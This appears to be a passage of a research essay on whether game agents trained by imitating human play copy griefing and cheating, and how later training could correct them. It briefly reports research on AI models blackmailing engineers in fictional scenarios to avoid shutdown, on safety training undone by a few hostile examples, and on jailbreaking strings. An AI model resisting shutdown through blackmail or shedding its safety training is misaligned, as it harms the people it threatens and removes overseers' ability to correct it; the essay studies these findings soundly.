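Here r is how well each expert does in a situation, and g is each expert's share of the examples of that situation. With griefing, the relationship between the two is probably reversed. In the earlier example, the server had only a few griefers, but they made up just over half of the players standing at other people's doors with explosives. If all the griefers then light the fuse and everyone else walks away, an agent would light it about half the time at ordinary temperature and every time at a temperature near zero.

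Very low temperatures can also make an agent useless. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent to imitate people playing the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The agent acts 16 times a second, and the probability that it should fire, jump or reload at any one moment seldom exceeds one half, so an agent that always took the likelier option would hardly ever shoot. Pearce and Zhu therefore used the likeliest choice for movement and aim, but sampled firing, jumping and reloading at their learned probabilities. This left firing, which does most of the harm in a shooter, without the protection that taking the likeliest choice can give.

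Some agents don't have a temperature setting of this kind. NitroGen, from Magne and colleagues, generates button presses from random noise without first assigning a probability to each option, so a developer would need another way to make it favour common behaviour.

### What an agent can copy at all

VPT's agent can't abuse anyone in chat, because Baker and colleagues didn't let it type freely. It can move, click, and select or drop items. Six of its keys (W, A, S, D, E and Q) can type letters in the recipe book's search bar, but that bar only searches for recipes, and the team never saw the agent type in it. NitroGen uses a gamepad with 16 buttons and two joysticks. Neither agent learned to type insults, even if players in the videos did. Being unable to chat also rules out most scams, because they need a conversation.

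This view doesn't rule out rudeness. In Rocket League, a football game with cars, players can send preset messages by pressing the gamepad's direction buttons twice, and they commonly use "What a save!" to taunt someone who has just let in a goal. In many shooters, players mock a dead opponent by crouching repeatedly over the body. Both taunts take a few button presses in response to something clearly visible on the screen, so a cloned agent could easily learn them.

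Cheats that reveal hidden information are harder to copy. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a small game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Across the training data, the expert opens each box half the time, so a model trained on those choices without the expert's knowledge can only guess.

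In the expert's games, opening a box always led to the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion. To calculate the chance correctly, the model must treat its own action as an intervention, which carries no information about what was already in the box.

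Like the expert, a player who uses a cheat to see opponents through walls has information that a clone lacks if the recording leaves out the cheat's display. From such a recording, the clone can learn that players sometimes aim at blank walls, and perhaps which corners are popular, but not where the enemy is. After aiming at a wall, it may act as though an opponent were about to appear, and hold its aim or start shooting. It would copy the cheater's behavior without gaining the advantage, and opponents might still report it for cheating.

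Honest players also act on things a clone can't perceive. Pearce and Zhu's agent had no sound, and they cropped out the radar map. A player who hears footsteps behind a wall will turn towards it, so an agent that stares at walls hasn't necessarily learned from cheaters. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the observations reveal what the expert knew. If a recording included the outlines that the cheat draws around hidden enemies, for instance, a clone could learn to follow them, but an ordinary screen wouldn't show them.

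Software that aims for the player is a different case, because the target is often visible. The frame shows the enemy and the recording captures the mouse snapping towards it, so a clone can learn to connect the two. The copy would be crude, since Pearce and Zhu's agent takes in an image of only 280 by 150 pixels and chooses from 19 horizontal and 13 vertical mouse movements. Their dataset may well include some players who used such software, because the recording script followed whoever was currently doing best on the server.

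An agent can copy an exploit in full if the exploit uses only ordinary inputs. The frames and button presses contain everything the trick requires, and the game responds to an agent's presses the same way it responds to a person's. Pearce and Zhu's agent sometimes picked up "bunnyhopping", a way of gaining speed by jumping repeatedly, though nobody had asked for it. An agent could learn a short sequence that duplicates valuables in the same way. Wrecking a house also requires only the screen and the mouse, so the optimistic view of this sort of griefing has to rely on the griefing being rare in the footage and on the sampling temperature.

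### Counting by opportunity

The rarity of misconduct can be measured in two ways. The overall rate is the share of all recorded play that is misconduct, and the opportunity rate is the share of chances for misconduct that players take. In the invented example of the wrecked bases, the overall rate is 0.1 per cent, but the opportunity rate is 20 per cent.

The opportunity rate matters more for an agent, because a clone learns what players do in each situation. Most Minecraft footage shows people digging, farming or walking about with nobody else's property in sight. An agent playing alone would have nobody else's property to wreck. If it moved to a busy server and spent 10 per cent of its time at other people's bases, a faithful clone would spend 2 per cent of its total time wrecking things, which is 20 times the overall rate in its footage.

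Kanervisto and colleagues found a harmless example of this. Their agent came from a 2019 competition to find diamonds in Minecraft. In the competition, crafting an item took a single command. Crafting a wooden pickaxe made up about 0.01 per cent of the actions in the data, and the team expected the agent to neglect such rare actions. But when three trained agents played 20 games, the probability of crafting the pickaxe was consistently above 50 per cent at moments when the agent had the materials it needed.

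The same agents rarely put down their crafting table, even when they needed it to make anything else. Placing one was also a very rare action in the data, so rarity alone doesn't predict what a clone will learn. When the researchers scripted the crafting steps, the three agents' scores rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent. The agents may have done better with the pickaxe because the network received a list of what the player was carrying, which makes it easy to tell when crafting is possible. An agent working only from the picture would find it harder to recognise somebody else's base, but teammates would be easier because many games mark them with a colour or a name.

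Lowering the temperature can reduce the chance of misconduct at each opportunity, but may not reduce it enough. Suppose the agent visits five bases in an evening, with a separate 20 per cent chance of wrecking each one. It then has a 67 per cent chance of wrecking at least one. If halving the temperature cuts the chance per visit to about 6 per cent, the chance of wrecking at least one base that evening is still about 26 per cent.

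Very small probabilities add up in the same way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied language models that pass a small test and then misbehave once they are handling far more requests. If the chance of misconduct at the i-th request is pᵢ, the chance of at least one case in n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of misconduct at each of 1,000 independent decisions, it has a 63 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once. At one decision every few seconds, 1,000 decisions take about an hour of play. Real decisions in a game aren't independent, since one bad act can lead to another. At the same average rate, misconduct would then be clustered, so more sessions would have none and the others would have more.

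A short trial could easily miss the problem. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of misconduct per decision has about a 10 per cent chance of showing any in a trial of 100 decisions. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so an average over ordinary requests can look reassuring. In the invented Minecraft example, all the risk lies in the 0.5 per cent of scenes that contain a base, so a trial in an empty world would not detect it.

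Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how likely each request was to produce the bad behaviour, instead of waiting for it to happen. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk in a set of 90,000, and their forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. If a cloned agent outputs probabilities, a developer could put it in front of a stranger's house, holding an axe, and read off the probability that it swings.

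## The view that agents should imitate everything and be corrected afterwards

A developer who finds that probability too high doesn't have to discard the agent. Language model developers face the same problem with what a base model learns from the web, and they mostly address it with further training. Some researchers think developers of game-playing agents should do the same. They would first train agents to imitate all players, including malicious ones, and then use later training to select the behaviour the developer wants.

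The main argument for keeping the mixed footage is that it helps agents learn to play competently. Much of what a griefer does in a match is ordinary play, such as steering round walls and pointing the camera somewhere useful, and an agent can learn from that. Mixed footage also shows people making mistakes and recovering from them. Agents trained by imitation drift into situations that skilled players avoid, so perfect runs don't show them how to recover. Clean recordings of the right behaviour may also be too scarce to train on.

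Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft proposed letting agents imitate everything and correcting them afterwards in the same paper where they warned about agents imitating malicious players. Their 2024 experiment covers about ten seconds of one game, but it takes an agent through every stage of the process.

### The Bleeding Edge experiment

On the Bleeding Edge map, each side starts on its own small island. Players appear at one of four nearby points and cross to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto different parts of the main island. People use all three pads, depending on where their opponents are, but the researchers wanted an agent that always took the same one. Reaching a pad takes about ten seconds if done well, and an agent pressing buttons at random never managed it.

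The base agent learned from 71,940 individual recordings of 8,788 matches. It received small images of the screen ten times a second and controlled 12 buttons and two joysticks. In 1,000 trials it reached a pad 56 per cent of the time, most often the middle one. The researchers attributed the failures to differences between the recordings and the trials. People had played thirteen characters, often in altered costumes, while the trials used only Ninja. The agent also began each trial with an empty memory, whereas the recordings included an opening animation.

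Next, the team selected 300 successful recordings of Ninja, 100 for each pad, cut each one off on arrival at the pad, and trained the agent on them with more cloning. This took less than an hour. The agent then reached a pad in 89 per cent of trials and went to the three pads more evenly.

To check whether the 9,875 hours of general play had mattered, the team trained an identical network on the 300 recordings alone. It failed about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the agent with the broad training. The researchers also noticed that the broadly trained agent would sometimes miss a pad, hit the wall behind it, turn around and come back, while the other agent kept running into the wall. None of the 300 recordings showed this recovery, since every one went directly to a pad.

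That observation comes from watching videos, without a count, but it is good support for the claim about recovering from errors. It doesn't show that the malicious footage contributed anything, since well-meaning players bump into walls too.

The next stage was preference training, which adjusts an agent using a reward model learned from judgments of which of two recordings is better. The team ran the fine-tuned agent 2,400 times, keeping 1,000 runs for training and the rest for checking. A program judged pairs of runs, a job normally done by people. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, and ranked runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher.

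The reward model gives each run τ a score r(τ). It follows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for turning comparisons into ratings, in which the chance that a judge prefers run w to run l depends on the difference between their scores:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum, over all judged pairs, of

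−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

where w is the run that won. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the penalty for that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13.

The researchers built the reward model on top of the fine-tuned agent's network, so it didn't have to learn to read the screen from scratch. With only about 100 comparisons, it agreed with the judging program on over 90 per cent of the test pairs. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

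For comparison, the team built another reward model that received its input from the game through a random, untrained layer. It was less accurate throughout, and for the right-hand pad its accuracy fell as comparisons were added, until it agreed with the judging program only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers suspect that it had learned to favour short runs from one starting point, where 84 per cent of the successful right-hand runs began. A reward model for griefing could go wrong in the same way, by learning to penalise a costume or an area of the map that griefers happened to use often.

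In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agent played, the reward model scored each finished run, and an update changed the agent to reduce

−r(τ) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …)

This is the same cloning penalty, but the agent now imitates its own play, and it imitates higher-scoring runs more strongly. The 600 updates, each on a batch of 16 runs, took over a day.

The agent learned to take the left-hand pad consistently, but needed most of the 600 updates. To speed this up, the researchers added a step before the reinforcement learning. They trained the agent to imitate the 20 per cent of the 1,000 training runs that the reward model scored highest. With this step, agents trained for either pad ended up reaching it nearly every time.

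| Stage | What the team counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random button presses | Any pad | 0% |
| Cloning 9,875 hours of play | Any pad | 56% |
| Cloning 300 chosen recordings only | Any pad | About 80% |
| Both kinds of cloning | Any pad | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning towards the right, without the top-20% step | Right-hand pad | About 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after the top-20% step | The chosen pad, left or right | Nearly 100% |

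### Why the right-hand pad was harder

The two outer pads look equally hard to reach, so the 40 per cent was a surprise. The researchers found that the fine-tuned agent's runs to the left-hand pad had begun fairly evenly at all four starting points, but only 1 per cent of its runs to the right-hand pad had begun on the right-hand side of the island. In the half of episodes that began on that side, the agent almost never went to the right-hand pad, so it almost never earned the reward that reinforcement learning needs to strengthen a behaviour.

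The fine-tuning seems to have caused this. The base agent's routes were more varied, and when the team applied reinforcement learning to it directly, it learned left and right more evenly, though more slowly and with lower final success. So the 300 tidy recordings made the agent more reliable but narrowed what it could learn next. The top-20% step helped because it made trips to the right-hand pad more common before reinforcement learning began. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a wide range of behaviour, since a developer can't easily select something the agent never does.

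None of this removed malicious play. The experiment selected one of three acceptable routes, using preferences from a program with access to exactly where each run ended. The trials stopped at the jump pad, before the agent met an opponent. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgments would usually be necessary and might be noisy. Judgments of griefing would probably be very noisy, because a judge often can't tell malice from incompetence.

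Removing a rare behaviour also differs from selecting a common one. The 100 comparisons that were enough to teach a route would come from about 15 runs, which make 105 pairs. If an agent griefs in 1 per cent of its runs, there is an 86 per cent chance that 15 runs contain no griefing, and the reward model would then learn nothing about it. Reinforcement learning would produce more cases, about 96 in 9,600 runs at the initial rate, but there would be fewer to learn from as griefing became rarer. A developer could partly solve this by staging opportunities to grief, for instance by starting every run next to a teammate or a stranger's house.

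### What reinforcement learning keeps and loses

Reinforcement learning changes a cloned agent's habits according to whether they pay. The effect is easiest to calculate when the developer adds a penalty for drifting away from the cloned agent, as OpenAI did with VPT. In the version common for language models, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence D(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the cloned agent and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best possible result is

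π(a | h) = π₀(a | h) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β set to 0.5, if the developer deducts one point for wrecking a base, the earlier agent's chance of wrecking one falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. If the reward takes no account of wrecking, the chance stays at exactly 20 per cent. If wrecking earns a point, perhaps because the loot counts towards the score, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. The formula also can't bring back anything that π₀ gives a probability of zero, which is an extreme case of the problem with the right-hand pad.

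A reward for winning would affect some kinds of misconduct very differently from others. Feeding, or dying on purpose, loses matches, so training for wins should strongly suppress it. Crouching over a dead opponent wastes perhaps a second, so it would mostly persist. Duplicating valuables helps a player win, so it would become more common.

Even without the drift penalty, habits that don't affect the reward have some protection. Such a habit turns up as often in high-scoring runs as in low-scoring ones, so on average the updates neither strengthen nor weaken it. But chance can strengthen or weaken it in any given batch, and because all of an agent's behaviour depends on the same weights, learning one thing can damage another, as VPT's team found with furnaces. An agent could lose good habits this way as easily as bad ones, and might stop holding its fire when a teammate walks past.

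Jelley and colleagues found they didn't need a drift penalty, probably because they changed so little of the network. Both the top-20% step and the reinforcement learning adjusted only the final layers, which turn the network's internal picture of the game into button presses. The earlier layers stayed as the fine-tuning had left them, and presumably kept most of what the agent had learned about the other two routes, even though it stopped taking them.

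### Toxic data that made correction easier

If later training mostly changes how a network uses what it has learned, then having learned about bad behaviour might even help. Li and colleagues tested this idea by applying several kinds of correction to two of their language models, the one trained with 10 per cent 4chan and the one trained only on cleaned text. Higher scores mean more toxic text.

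| Correction | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean model | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
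| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

With every method, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean model, despite starting out more toxic. The result for direct preference optimisation is probably the most relevant to agents. This method is a close relative of preference training that learns from preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. It barely changed the clean model, but it cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46 to 13. With ordinary fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to cloning a few hundred good recordings, the 4chan data improved the result by only about two points.

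Steering works differently. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from it while the model was writing. Their explanation for why 4chan helped is that a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measured the overlap for concept i as

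Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1 and j runs over all the other concepts. In a tiny network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the team added examples. If toxicity has a direction more or less to itself, pushing against it disturbs less of everything else.

Experiments with language models gave some support to this view. Simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than from that of one trained on clean data, although the average difference was only about one percentage point.

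Strong steering made the 10 per cent model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had before. Weak steering raised the penalty only to 2.65. The corrected model also remained vulnerable to a determined attacker. When the researchers searched for strings of text that would make it comply with harmful requests, they succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time even with strong steering, compared with 46 per cent for the clean model.

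The amount of 4chan data mattered too. With direct preference optimisation, 5 per cent gave roughly half the benefit of 10 per cent, and the benefit was shrinking by 20 per cent. Li and colleagues didn't test anything between 0 and 5 per cent. If griefing makes up 0.1 per cent of a game's footage, the agent may see too little of it to form a clear concept of griefing but enough to copy it.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found a drawback to leaving harmful material out of training. It compared four versions of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained only on safe text, and the others were also trained on material derived from harmful text, starting at different points. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four when given the beginning of a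 harmful request to complete. The safest were the versions whose training included the derived material only after the first 20 or 60 per cent.

But these models were never trained on the raw harmful material. Another language model had first rewritten it to explain the dangers, or turned it into conversations in which the harmful request is refused. Some versions of the experiment also added warning tags. This is much harder with gameplay, because nobody can rewrite a recording of a player blowing up a house to explain why that was wrong. The result supports teaching a model about harm, which is not quite the same as letting it imitate everything.

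### How deep the correction goes

The case for correcting afterwards is weaker if the correction is easy to undo, as it often is in language models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects the evidence. In one line of work, as few as 10 hostile training examples undid a model's safety training. Another found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so the model learns to open with a refusal but may behave much as it did before the training if it gets past those tokens.

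Ji and colleagues offered a general explanation in 2025. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises their finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour a model learned in earlier fine-tuning, but behaviour from its original training is far more robust. If cloned agents work the same way, behaviour learned from the thousands of hours of mixed play would outlast behaviour learned from the few hundred corrective recordings.

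An agent like NitroGen is meant to be trained further by other people, so a studio could train a corrected version on harmless recordings of its own game and gradually weaken the correction without noticing. This would matter little for an agent inside a finished game, because players can't retrain it. Sam and colleagues tested their language models after a round of training on school mathematics because earlier work had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

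Bad data can also have effects that don't appear until later. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a small artificial setting in which a model learned good and bad versions of many tasks, then was trained for 3,000 steps on only the good versions. When the researchers then trained it to misbehave on one hard task, the misbehaviour spread to other tasks. With more bad examples in the original training, the spread, measured relative to the change on the hard task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For easy tasks, the original mixture made little difference.

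Correction may also hold only in situations like those used for training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models and has worked on this problem for years, so a studio correcting an agent trained by imitation should probably not expect to do better by default.

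*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes how leading models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce its misbehaviour in audits that were not part of the training. After that training, a good score on the scenarios was also not much evidence of good behaviour. Similarly, an agent trained not to break houses on one test server could pass every trial there and still break them elsewhere. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour worked better, but that is hardly an option for an agent that takes in images and outputs button presses.

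Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes for all ten behaviours left the models' other capabilities intact.

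All ten of those failures already had public benchmarks, often several. For privacy violations, the agents could use three. Griefing by cloned agents has no public benchmark, so a developer would have to build tests first, use some of them to find a correction, and hold back the rest to check whether the correction also works on them.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model's early training matters after correction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Documents about well-behaved AI made no lasting difference either. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit of documents about well-behaved AI survived later training. Misbehaviour sometimes rose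 again afterwards, but stayed well below that of models trained without those documents. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for the increase.

Both experiments used documents that describe how AI systems behave, whereas gameplay footage shows an agent directly what to do. This makes the footage closer to the toxic text in Gehman and colleagues' work on GPT-2. Some toxicity remained after they trained the model further on harmless documents, so they asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" what it was trained on.

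Almost no research has examined how deeply correction changes game-playing agents. Jelley and colleagues tested their corrected agent on the island where they had trained it, with the same character, for the first seconds of a match. We can't infer from its nearly perfect score there how it would treat its teammates after landing on the main island.

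## The view that a humanlike player includes human faults

Some developers want a cloned agent to keep its human faults, so they have no reason to correct them. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, describe the goal of a humanlike chess program as choosing moves the way a player of a given strength would, "including their mistakes". In a multiplayer game, the same goal might produce agents that sulk and sabotage their teammates.

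Whether a humanlike player has human faults depends on what "humanlike" means. Researchers use the word for an agent that matches what people do, one that seems human to a judge, and sometimes one that behaves as a decent player would.

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

Behavioural cloning aims to make an agent take each action as often as people do in the same situation. In the earlier example of the axe and the neighbour's house, an agent that never chopped would therefore be a slightly worse imitation than one that chopped 3 per cent of the time.

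An agent could match people's behaviour moment by moment and still spread its misconduct differently across matches. Suppose 2 per cent of players are griefers who spoil every match they join, and everyone else behaves well. An agent that remembers only a few seconds can't behave consistently as either type for long, so it might misbehave briefly in every match. The total amount of griefing could be the same, but every match with the agent would include some. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) similarly expect an agent trained on the general population to behave like an average of its players.

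If humanlike means seeming human to a judge, a fault matters only when the judge sees it and associates it with people. In the BotPrize, a contest in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004, judges tried to tell bots from human players. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) describes a winning bot whose makers noticed that people with a grudge will chase one enemy even when it hurts their chances, and could make the bot do the same. According to UT Austin's *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human*, the judges took the bot for a person more often than they did half of the human players. It's unclear how much the grudges helped. For close combat, the team searched for networks that fought well and found that these already fought much as people do.

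A decent player, in the third sense, misses shots and gets lost but doesn't shoot teammates. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a match of Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a turn-based combat game, to show how emotions affect the way people play. The computer had two soldiers left against one, and one of its soldiers was blocking the other's shot. It fired anyway, killed both its own soldier and the enemy, and won the match. Human players rarely do this. The program chose its moves by searching for good outcomes, not by imitating people, so learning from human play might have made it less likely to shoot its own soldier.

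Rare misconduct barely affects the usual scores for matching human play. One such score, move-matching accuracy, measures how often the action a model rates most likely is the one the person took. In the axe example, a model that always predicts walking on scores 97 per cent. An agent that chose at random in the same proportions as the players would match them only about 94 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A model therefore scores slightly higher if it leaves the vandalism out.

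Another score compares whole distributions. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, trained shooter bots on 48.6 hours of play by 28 people. They compared the bots' habits, P, with the players', Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D is the same divergence as in the cloning loss. That loss is infinite if an agent rules out something people do, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. If 3 per cent of people chop and the agent never does, the divergence is only about 0.01. The bot that Justesen and colleagues judged closest to human differed from people by 0.008 to 0.011 in shots fired per round. A bot that left out all the vandalism would be about as close. They measured things like shots, kills and walking speed, but not misconduct.

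### Chess programs that copy mistakes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess networks that is the best-developed attempt to copy human faults. Ordinary chess engines are far too strong for most people, so websites weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they look. This makes them lose more often but doesn't make them play like people. Weakened versions of Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and the stronger versions were generally better at predicting even weak players. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched the human move at most 46 per cent of the time.

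The researchers trained Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela, on games between people on the website Lichess. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to the 1900s, and trained each on 12 million games. They then tested every version on roughly 500,000 positions from each band. Each version best predicted the moves of players near its own rating, with accuracy peaking at 50.8 per cent for the 1100 version and 52.9 per cent for the 1900 version. Looking ahead, which makes an engine stronger, made Maia's predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia was also almost always better than Leela at predicting blunders.

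An accuracy of 53 per cent is better than it sounds, because even a perfect model of amateur play would score far below 100 per cent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which adapts Maia's successor to individual players from a small number of their games, points out that the same person may choose different moves in the same position.

Later programs have improved on Maia by a few percentage points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating, scored 51.6 per cent. *Maia-2* (2024), which covers all ratings with one network, scored 52.0. Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), scored 55.9, and Maia-3, the program introduced in *Chessformer*, scored 57.1. *Otter* (2026), which takes account of time and earlier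 moves, reports 55.23 per cent against 53.25 for Maia-2, though the Maia-2 figure comes from Maia-2's own tests.

Accuracy in predicting moves is a weak measure of a player's style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on the games of particular players and gained only 0.5 per cent in average accuracy. The paper interprets this small gain as evidence that accuracy is a limited measure for agents meant to have a style. A tendency to grief would probably be just as hard to detect from an accuracy score.

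Dziwniel and Lu measured how closely networks match the rate at which people blunder when short of time. The training data for Maia and Maia-3 left out every position after a player first fell below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu kept those positions and trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which received the clock times and the pace of recent moves. When people had less than 5 per cent of their time left, they blundered in 11.6 per cent of positions. In the same positions, the network with the clock blundered 11.4 per cent of the time and the one without it 9.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the first network the same boards with a false clock that showed plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

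The network without clock information played worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who were short of it, apparently because it had learned an average of both. Griefing also depends on circumstances, such as a failed surrender vote in League of Legends. An agent without information about the vote would tend to sabotage its team too rarely after a failed vote and too often the rest of the time.

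So a cloned agent can reproduce human mistakes at very nearly the human rate, but it doesn't have to reproduce misconduct too. A blunder is a failure of skill and is rarely meant to annoy the opponent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also note that Lichess has some of the most advanced measures for removing cheaters "and other bad actors". Maia learned human error from games that the site had already screened for misconduct, which suggests that a developer can keep the errors without the misconduct.

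Chess players also have few ways to be unpleasant. One is to let the clock run down in a lost position instead of resigning. Dziwniel and Lu's program predicts both thinking time and resignation, so it could presumably learn this habit if enough losing players had it.

### Why a developer might keep the faults

Justesen and colleagues write that bots that play like people can fill empty places in a match, replace someone who drops out, imitate a particular player for others to practise against, or test new maps and items. Dziwniel and Lu add tools that show learners the moves someone at their level would make, and systems that catch cheats by spotting games too strong to be human. All of these uses require ordinary mistakes, but few require malice.

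Playtesting is the best argument for including malice in a humanlike agent. A designer may want to know whether players can trap a teammate in a doorway or duplicate gold, and a well-behaved bot would never try. An agent trained to maximise gold might find the duplication trick faster, but an imitator would give a better idea of how many people will use it. A studio that wants to predict which matches will turn nasty also needs a model that includes nasty players. Neither use requires putting the agent in matches with the public, so a studio could keep one copy for testing and prediction and correct another for release.

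The case is weaker for opponents in a finished game. The computer drivers in the Forza Motorsport racing games, called Drivatars, used to imitate real players, including their crashes into other cars. GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport* reports that earlier games needed a switch to limit the drivers' aggression, and that the developers eventually "ripped it all out". Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI* also reports that the old system reproduced unsafe driving. The studio wanted clean racing, although it could have defended the crashes as realistic.

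Still, players may enjoy a villain if they know it's a machine. Windows Central's *Forza Horizon 6 players have it out for bowie knife99* describes the reaction to a computer driver notorious for ramming players. They complained, joked about it and set out to ram it back. The driver probably didn't copy its aggression from humans, since Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System* says the newer drivers don't learn from human data.

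### Tests that reward the way an agent moves

A developer may be able to leave out the malice without making an agent seem less human. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded people and agents walking to a marked spot in a combat game. The agents had learned by reinforcement to get there quickly. The researchers switched off attacks and special abilities, so the players could do little except move. They showed pairs of videos to 60 judges and asked which was more likely to show a human player.

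The judges picked the real person 84 per cent of the time against an agent that could see a coarse image of the scene, and 77 per cent of the time against one that received only numbers such as its position. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the first one more humanlike. A different group of judges compared each agent with people, and the researchers suggest that a judge's opinion may depend on what else that judge has seen.

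Two years later, a new agent passed the test without learning from human recordings, so it could not have picked up any player's vices. For *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues watched the old agents and noticed that they swung the camera wildly, kept hitting walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The researchers added a small penalty for each habit and let the new agent turn in smaller increments. Judges recruited online could no longer distinguish its videos from a person's at a rate significantly different from chance.

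People took less than half a minute on average to walk to a marked spot, and a fight would give an agent more chances to look odd. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested a bot in whole rounds of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, in which one team defends a bomb and the other tries to defuse it. The bot, MLMove, draws on 123 hours of professional play. Eight times a second, a small network chooses among 97 movements for each player: 16 directions at three speeds, with or without a jump, plus standing still. Hand-written rules control aiming and shooting.

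Fifteen people, from beginners to top-ranked players, watched eight rounds played in four ways: by the professionals, by MLMove, by a bot whose movement followed rules written over several months, and by the game's built-in bots. They ranked the four by how well the movement matched what they expected of people. The professionals came first and MLMove second, rated 16 to 59 per cent higher than the other two bots. Expert judges noticed that MLMove's players took advantage when an enemy was busy with a teammate, but also that MLMove's players jittered and searched places they had already cleared.

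MLMove shows that a developer can train a model on one part of human play, such as movement, and write rules for another, such as shooting. Its rules allow it to shoot only when the crosshair is on an enemy, so it cannot learn to shoot teammates deliberately, whatever its recordings contain. It could still learn to annoy other players by where it stands, for example by blocking a doorway, though professional matches probably contain little of that.

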